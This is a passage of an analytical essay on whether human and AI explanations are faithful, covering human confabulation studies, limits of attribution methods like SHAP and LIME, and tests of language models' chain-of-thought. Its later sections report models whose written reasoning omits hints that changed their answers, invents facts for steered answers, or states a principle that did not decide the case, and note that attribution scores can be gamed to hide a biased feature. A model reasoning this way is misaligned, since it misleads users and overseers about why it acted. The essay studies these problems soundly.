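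A recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stockings study. It says that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process, and that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. This may well succeed in defending introspection, since a shopper could have been aware of comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better. But it is a much weaker defence of the shoppers' explanations, because they were wrong about what caused their choices, and the cause is what someone refused a loan wants to know.

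### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, and each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In his most famous demonstration, he and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then chose related pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

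Yampolskiy cites split-brain experiments as evidence that people are "black boxes" too. These experiments are the closest human parallel to a post-hoc explanation, because the process that produced the words was physically cut off from the one that made the choice. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about how often people with intact brains explain choices without access to the process that made them.

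Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced something similar in healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Even counting suspicions voiced afterwards, they detected no more than 26% of the switches. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

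Some of the participants' explanations had to be false, because they praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others partly reflected the real choice, as when one participant said she had chosen a solemn-looking woman because the woman smiled. Three raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons given for real and switched choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) again found very few differences in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports the same blindness with abstract patterns and with men's faces.

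These results don't go far enough to support what Johansson and colleagues call a "radical reading", on which people's reasons for their real choices are also in doubt and truthful reporting is what needs proof. A true reason and an invented one can sound alike, and many of the reasons were so general, such as "she has a nice face", that they would have suited either photograph. The similarity does show that a listener can't pick out the false reasons by how they sound, which is the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised about plausible explanations from machines.

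### Judges before and after lunch

Choosing between photographs matters little, which raises the question of whether people do better when the stakes are high. Those who fear that developers will train networks to rationalise their decisions rely on a study of parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) recorded when judges took their two daily food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

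The judges did not hear parole cases in random order, so the drop in favourable rulings before breaks may not mean that hungry or tired judges refuse parole and then invent legal reasons. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that timing alone could produce much of the steep drop, even if hunger never changed a ruling. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the end of the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals.

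Glöckner concludes that the original study overestimates the effect, which leaves room for a smaller one. Even a real effect wouldn't make the judges' stated reasons worthless. A judge who cites a prisoner's violent record may be naming the main cause of the refusal but leaving out her own tiredness, which tipped a close case. Her explanation is still unfaithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, but she hasn't made up the whole reason. The parole study is therefore weaker evidence that people confabulate than the photograph experiments are, although it sounds the most alarming.

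### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to accuse regulators of a double standard. They quote a House of Lords committee that wanted no AI system to make decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Nobody asks that of a judge, who may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. The judge can say how much weight she gave to each factor, but not how her brain arrived at those weights.

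Zerilli and colleagues propose that machines should explain their decisions at the level people use with one another, as Sarkar's employee did when he blamed a cancelled bus for his lateness. For example, a car insurer's algorithm could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They support a legal right to explanation, as long as it doesn't require inspecting the system's "innards".

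Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

The experiments give some support to the first premise, but the second is doubtful. Equal transparency might still be too little, and transparency may be much easier to improve in a machine. A lender can run an application through its network again with only the postcode changed, but nobody can have a judge hear the same case afresh at a different time of day. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard for machines would probably be fair if they became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has argued that algorithms have more potential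 for transparency. The ease of rerunning a decision is a good reason to think they do, at least for anyone with access to the system. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

The public already seems to hold such a double standard. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute it to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

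One better reason to treat human explanations differently is that we can keep questioning a person. If a loan officer says he rejected an applicant because of low income, the applicant's lawyer can produce a customer who earned less and got the loan, and the officer has to answer. But this challenge depends on the comparison with the second customer, because questioning alone can fail completely. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Nisbett and Wilson recount that Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of, from tactful to blunt, whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always denied it.

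Giving a reason can also commit a person to following it. Once the officer has said that the minimum income is 35,000, her colleagues can hold her to it, and a reason that began as a rationalisation may become the rule she follows. This fits the evidence that people report their reasons best where a profession sets and enforces rules. Citing a threshold to explain a network's decision doesn't change the network's weights. The lender could promise to honour the threshold, but that would bind only the lender, which would have to override the network whenever its decisions departed from the threshold. Zerilli and colleagues reply to a related worry about accountability that machines need no threat of punishment because they have no bad incentives, but the company that decides what to tell refused applicants does have such incentives.

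Finally, a human explanation comes from a mind much like the listener's. We know that people get tired and dislike one another, so we can allow for those influences when someone explains a decision. But the outsiders in the job-application study shared the readers' mistakes as well as their insights, so similarity helps only where our common theories about people are right. We can't rely even on those theories with a neural network, since few listeners would suspect that a misspelling had changed a language model's answer.

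None of this means we should demand perfectly faithful explanations. People have never given them, and we rightly accept a doctor's or a judge's reasons anyway. But false explanations can still do harm. When researchers asked insomniacs why they slept badly, they blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked causes like an overheated bedroom or smoking just before bed. If the bedroom was the problem, they would have looked for the wrong cure. The applicant from postcode A who is told only about her income could likewise spend a year working for a rise and be refused again.

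## Proofs and tests of explanations computed from outside the network

When a lender's network refuses someone, software can compute an explanation. An attribution method gives each input, such as income or postcode, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The most common methods work from outside the network. They change the inputs and record the output, or measure how steeply the output responds, without identifying what any neuron represents. Because the scores come from a defined procedure, mathematicians can prove what they do and don't reveal, and engineers can compare them with the network's behaviour.

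### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In an image network every pixel is an input, and a basic saliency map shows the gradient's size at each pixel. For the invented applicant who earns 30,000 and lives in postcode A, the gradient for income is 0.5, which means that each extra 10,000 would raise the network's output by half a point, at least near her present income.

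LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers a wider neighbourhood. It fits a simple model *g* to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the application, choosing the *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the network, and *π* gives more weight to copies that resemble the original application. *L* measures how far *g*'s outputs are from the network's, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by counting the features it uses. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) calls *L* a measure of "unfaithfulness". LIME alters the inputs itself, so it is partly protected against the mistake in Rudin's example, where a model fitted to existing records used race as a stand-in for age and criminal history.

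On the invented network LIME can do very well. If all the copies have incomes above 20,000 and the penalty for complexity is negligible, the best fit is

*g* = 0.5*x* − 4*p* + 1

which matches the network exactly in that range. It goes wrong for lower incomes. The equation implies that anyone in postcode B with any income at all gets a loan, whereas the network refuses people there who earn 10,000 or less.

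SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The members here are the input features. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's average output when the features in the set *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other applicants. In the notation of Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, the score of feature *i* out of *d* features comes to

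Φᵢ = Σ [ |*T*|! (*d* − |*T*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*) ]

The sum runs over every set *T* of the other features. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to *T*. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that every order of adding the features counts equally. The scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output.

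### What a Shapley value hides

With two features, the formula averages the effect of adding a feature first and the effect of adding it second. Suppose three lenders give applicants risk points based on two facts, existing debt and a new job, and refuse anyone with more than 4 points. The applicant has both, and SHAP compares her with somebody who has neither.

| Model | Neither | Debt only | New job only | Both | Score for debt | Score for new job |
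| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Additive | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reversing | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the combined model, debt adds nothing if it comes first and 10 points if it comes after the new job, so its score is 5. The same goes for the new job. In the additive model, each fact adds 5 points regardless of the other, so the scores are again 5 and 5.

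The applicant's options differ between the two models despite these identical scores. With the combined model, she could get the loan by paying off her debt, or by waiting until her job is no longer new. With the additive model, either step alone would leave her with 5 points, and the lender would refuse her again. The scores are even more misleading for the reversing model. Debt gets a score of zero, which suggests that it doesn't matter, but paying it off would raise her from 6 points to 10. The score is zero because debt adds 4 points for people in settled jobs and removes 4 for people in new ones, and the average of the two is zero.

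Shapley values also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The original network gives the applicant from postcode A an output of −1.5. Compared with someone who earns 40,000 in postcode B, her income scores −0.5 and her postcode −4. Compared with someone who earns 10,000 in postcode B, her income scores +0.75 and her postcode −3.25. The lender could therefore tell her that her income counted against her or in her favour, and the arithmetic would be right either way. In postcode A the network gives the same output for an income of 10,000 as for 30,000, so the +0.75 comes entirely from the effect her income would have had in postcode B.

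In practice SHAP averages over many comparison applicants, which stops the lender from choosing a convenient one. But the average mixes comparisons like these two, and the applicant can't separate them.

### Scores that cannot beat guessing

These examples are small and I chose the numbers to make the point, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general for methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if its scores add up to the output minus the average output for some baseline group. It is "linear" if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

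The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved within some range around its present value. She must use only the scores to choose between two descriptions, for example that the output rises with income in that range or that it falls. The theorem assumes that the baseline group includes some values outside the range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave in either way inside the range and to follow simple bent lines outside it, which is true of reasonably large networks built with the max(0, …) step.

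Let sensitivity be her guaranteed chance of rejecting the first description when the second is true, and specificity her guaranteed chance of keeping the first when it is true. Then for any way of reading the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this, with both at 0.5. A user who knows only the scores and that the model belongs to this broad class has no better guarantee than someone who ignores the scores and guesses.

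The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose a model's output is 2 for an applicant who earns 30,000, and the average for everyone else is 1. Her income scores +1 whether the output rises or falls around 30,000, because the score depends on people whose incomes may be far from hers. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to shape the rest of the model to produce any score, whatever the model's behaviour near the applicant.

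They apply the theorem to three tasks:

- deciding whether the output responds to small changes in a feature;
- recourse, which means finding out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result;
- detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model ought to ignore.

This is a worst-case result, and hardly anybody trains networks specifically to defeat SHAP. But the failures also occur in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the curves *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the curve's slope between a quarter and half of the time.

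There are several ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably reveals whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, which complete and linear methods can't guarantee. And a user who is free to query the model can try the change she cares about. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it responds to ten features, perhaps ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for a whole photograph. Still, it matters for the dilemma that a person can find out from outside the network how a feature affects a decision, even though the theorem shows that she can't do it from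 these scores alone.

### Interactions and the size of an exact explanation

Bordt and von Luxburg worked out what the scores would have to contain to avoid this loss of information. Their analysis splits a model into an effect for each feature on its own, an extra effect for each pair, another for each group of three, and so on. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

Φᵢ = *f*ᵢ + ½ Σ *f*ᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ *f*ᵢⱼₖ + …

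SHAP gives each feature all of its own effect, half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every three-way effect, and so on. In the combined lending model, the only effect is a pair effect of 10, which SHAP splits into a score of 5 for each feature. Nobody can tell from these scores alone whether the features act together or separately.

Bordt and von Luxburg define "*n*-Shapley values", which give separate scores to groups of up to *n* features. They prove that these scores reproduce a model exactly if the model has no interactions among more than *n* features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case *n* = 1, so they are exact for models that only add up the separate effects of each feature. People can usually understand such models without SHAP. If a model has interactions among more than *n* features, other models can have the same scores.

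Exact explanations soon require very many scores. The mortgage network in Yampolskiy's example had 100 features, so it would need 100 ordinary scores. Adding a score for every pair of features brings the total to 5,050, and adding one for every group of three brings it to 166,750. A blogger who signs as Jessica heard von Luxburg present this work at a 2023 workshop and concluded that the guarantees cover the simple models for which people hardly need explanations.

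That lesson applies to explanations that divide credit among features, but there are other kinds. Bordt and von Luxburg themselves discuss a classifier that finds the most similar past cases and copies their outcome. It contains very large interactions when broken down into feature effects, but its decisions are easy to explain because a user can look at the few past cases that determined them.

Scores can also be given to groups of related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed for those functions. In the combined lending model, a single score of 10 for "debt together with a new job" would be accurate and short. But someone has to find the right groups first, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

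### Newer theorems about short explanations

Since 2025, several papers have tried to prove limits on explanations in general. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a cleaner version of Yampolskiy's compression argument. It measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. It then proves in a few lines that any explanation model simpler than the original by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input. If the two never differed, the shorter program would also compute the original model, and the original would not be as complex as supposed.

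This is true but modest, since one disagreement in a billion cases is enough to satisfy it. Rao adds a result that favours explanations of single decisions. For any limit on complexity, the average error of the best explanations of small neighbourhoods is no greater than the maximum error of the best explanation of the whole model.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove something stronger. They show that four things can't all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

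−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

*Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y* for the input *x*, so the first term is small when the model performs well. *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. A completely faithful explanation, by their definition, must let a computer recover the model's probabilities for all possible answers to any number of decimal places. Someone with such an explanation could write *y* in a code of about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) symbols. The explanation and the code together would then describe *y*, so their combined length cannot be less than *C*(*y* | *x*).

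The result matters for a chatbot that writes essays, because a long answer may take thousands of symbols to specify even for someone who knows the question. It hardly matters for a single loan decision, where the answer is "yes" or "no". A program that prints "no" is tiny, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny. Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. They leave partly faithful explanations for future work. An incomplete explanation may still identify everything that mattered to a decision, which is enough to meet the standard of Barez and colleagues.

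A different problem arises when two features carry much the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. The model can rely on either with almost equal success, and which one it favours may depend on the random numbers used to start training. If the same model is trained twenty times on the same data, SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the rest.

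Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect what each model does, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Among equally good models, some rely more on income and others more on the debt ratio, so any fixed order of the two is wrong for some models. They verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more separately trained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated.

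Whether this instability is a fault depends on who wants the explanation. A scientist studying whether income predicts default shouldn't trust one model's ranking, and averaging helps her. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about the model used in her case. If that model relied on income, "income" may be a faithful answer even though a retrained model would have relied on something else, and the average over 25 other models could be wrong about hers. She might still object that her reason depended on a random number, but that is a complaint about the lender's model, not SHAP.

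### Tests on trained networks

The theorems show that failures are possible but not how common they are, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (on subjects from credit approval to the age of abalone) and three of images. For a sample of cases, they used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method was much better than chance. There was also no way to tell in advance which method would work.

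An older, more basic test checked whether an explanation depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the saliency maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but some others, including those from a method called Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. These looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects in a photograph without any trained network. They had probably seemed convincing because people expect a network that recognises a bird to use the bird's outline. Passing this test proves little, though, because a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

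In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same models and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered. Data scientists faced with these conflicts tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the invented applicant, the gradient for income is +0.5 because more income would help her, and the SHAP score against an earner of 40,000 is −0.5 because she earns less than that. If a lender prints one of these numbers in a letter under the heading "reasons for our decision", the applicant won't know what it measures. An engineer who wants to mislead her can also build a model for which LIME or SHAP gives little weight to a biased feature that decides the outcome.

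The methods are hard to grade on ordinary networks because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, nobody has correct scores to compare them with. Researchers often measure a LIME-style model's average error over the neighbourhood of a case instead. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that this average can mislead, because an explanation can be accurate over the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for the inputs that share the features it names, which are the ones a reader will apply it to. For one restricted type of linear explanation, however, a small average error was in practice a good sign that the explanation was also accurate for those inputs.

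The newest benchmarks supply the missing answers by using models whose workings are known. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses models that detect particular groups of atoms in molecules. Since the correct attribution is known for every molecule, any departure from it must be the explanation method's error. Gradient-based methods and a version of SHAP clearly outperformed GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for this type of network, which were mostly no better than chance. Even so, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, scored a carbon atom outside the nitrogen-containing target group higher than the group itself.

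SHAP and Integrated Gradients did fairly well on *WOMBAT* and very badly in the earlier experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. *WOMBAT* tests whether a method can find the atoms that a model uses, while the earlier experiments tested whether its scores predict what happens when an input goes up or down. The results are compatible because a method can find the right part of the input and still mislead people about what would happen if they changed it.

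A third result fits this pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features, each a pattern that a separate tool had extracted from a language model's activations. The paper then strengthened the features directly and measured what changed. SHAP's scores correlated weakly with how much each feature mattered (about 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups, where 1 would be perfect), but did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. In the simpler set-up, the plain weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

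### Where external methods still help

Both the proofs and the tests show that attribution scores are a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed, especially when a network has many interacting inputs. But the methods can be exact for simple models, and gradients and LIME sometimes work well on tables with a few columns. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that external attribution can succeed for language models in principle, but that standard training does nothing to ensure that it will. These findings support only the weak form of the critics' argument, not the strong form.

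It also suggests treating the scores as guesses to be tested. Suppose a hospital's network diagnoses pneumonia, and a saliency map highlights a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. The map may be wrong, but an engineer can erase the watermark and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, she has found a serious fault, whether or not the map's method is theoretically sound. Testing a wrong guess takes only a few minutes, and without the map she might have had to test thousands of regions.

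Many practitioners seem to use the methods in roughly this way. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and about half were trying to debug a model. About three-quarters said that some kind of explanation method had been moderately or significantly helpful. The sample is small, and people who work with these tools have some reason to think well of them. Their checking was also patchy. Of those surveyed, 24% either hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and more had chosen a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%).

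Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should give up trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations, but they accept that the tools are useful to developers for debugging. Part of their case rests on a definition that counts every explanation of a black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This definition settles very little, because people can test an explanation whose faithfulness is unknown.

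The engineer can run such a test because she has access to the network, but a refused applicant has only the letter. If the lender uses SHAP to draft its reasons, it should at least rerun the application with the named features changed before sending them, and tell the applicant the result.

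## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

When asked, language models give explanations of their answers in plain English. Even if Sarkar is right that these explanations can't draw on the process that produced the answers, they may still be true. Researchers have used counterfactual tests to measure how often they are.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse applicants. If the bank asks for the decision first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have caused the decision. The model's explanation is then post hoc, like a LIME score, even though it comes from the same network that made the decision.

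The bank could instead have the model write out its reasoning before it decides. A language model computes each new word from the text before it, so this chain of thought becomes an input to the decision. If the model has written that the applicant's debts are too high for her income, those words may contribute to the refusal. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer.

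A chain of thought can also have no effect on the answer, and researchers can test this by altering it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked Claude models' answers. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before writing its reasoning. A simple statistical test could predict the final answer from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations towards another answer made the model switch. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes invented facts to support it and sometimes argued from true facts that didn't support it, much as Gazzaniga's patient explained the shovel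 by mentioning the chicken shed. Post-hoc reasoning is less likely on problems that a model can't solve without writing down the steps.

### The hint test

Much of the evidence about chains of thought comes from a test that Miles Turpin and colleagues used in 2023. By Young's account, they added something to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. The models' answers moved towards it, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. Young's own version has four steps:

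1. The model answers a question with four options.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint in favour of a wrong option, for example a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher counts the hint as influential. All other cases drop out.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

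The score is the share of influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges. If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 25, the score is 25%.

That was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in a well-known 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Young, who reports these figures, adds that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for lack of space. The Anthropic study also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

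Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and got much higher scores, from 39.7% to 89.9%. He scored the 10,276 influenced answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, he accepted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords, such as "professor believes", and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

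| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

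The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A chain of thought would pass the keyword search if it mentioned the professor's view, included a promise to work the problem out independently and then reached the professor's answer. It could still mislead a reader about what determined that answer.

Scores also depend on the choice of hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model. He also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So none of these percentages is a general rate of faithfulness, even for one model.

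By the stricter measure, the models' explanations were least likely to acknowledge the influence of an expert's opinion or of an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. This is worrying because users often state opinions to chatbots but rarely give them a stolen answer key.

What a user learns also depends on whether she sees the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but in only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress these references. They may instead be missing because final answers are short and seldom report how the model arrived at them. Either way, a company that displays only the final answer leaves out most of the references to the hint.

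The scoring is imperfect because, with only four options, an answer can match the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. More seriously, the test counts only hints that worked, so a model could score 100% by citing every hint as a reason for its answer, even those it ignored.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

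In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are merely incomplete. They argue that any verbal explanation must compress a computation spread over a whole network, so it will leave out some things that mattered.

In one study of three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Replacing each of the failed chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in 60% of cases in one, so the written reasoning had been contributing to those answers. A further analysis showed that an unmentioned hint can act through the chain of thought. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down facts that favour C, and those facts then lead it to answer C.

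The researchers also asked the same questions many times. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that the first model tends to leave the hint out for brevity. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a line of hidden data or a pattern of black squares beside the right options, which suggests that those omissions had another cause.

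Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make everything else in a chain of thought false. But their results offer little reassurance to someone who relies on the explanation. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, it was causally important, so the standard of Barez and colleagues requires the explanation to identify it. The opinion may have influenced the answer through the facts about C, but a reader who sees only those facts will wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's opinion. The lender's explanation, "your income was too low," had the same fault. The reader also gets only one explanation rather than the best of 16.

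### Whether explanations help to predict the next answer

Hint tests are also becoming less useful because newer models follow planted hints less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the next, a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model.

The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each question described a case and had two possible answers. Some questions asked whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and others asked whether an employee will soon resign. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, for a total of 7,000.

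Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and guessed how the model would answer the second. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. An equal rise, from 0.85 to 0.95, would give 0.67. The score is zero if explanations don't help and negative if they make the predictions worse.

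Explanations from all 18 models made their answers easier to predict. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, and a predictor that knew its usual answers perfectly would have scored 77.8%, so better explanations could still raise the score substantially.

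*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related test in which both human users and language models predicted a model's behavior from its explanations, also with positive results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared fill-in-the-blank explanations that named an influential sentence with versions that a language model had rewritten to read better. The fill-in-the-blank explanations were substantially more helpful for making these predictions.

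Some explanations made prediction worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models.

In one example, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it was following the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Under that principle, GPT-5.2 should still have continued, but it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

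The stated principle is respectable and widely held, but it didn't decide these cases. Since only the genders had changed, they are the obvious explanation, though a single pair of answers from a somewhat random system can't prove it. However, hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while a change in race, sex or age did not. The models apparently had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

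### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

An explanation can help predict a model's answers without being faithful, because a sensible guess about why a patient might have heart disease will often help too. Nisbett and Wilson's method of comparing explanations with outsiders' guesses is a stricter test.

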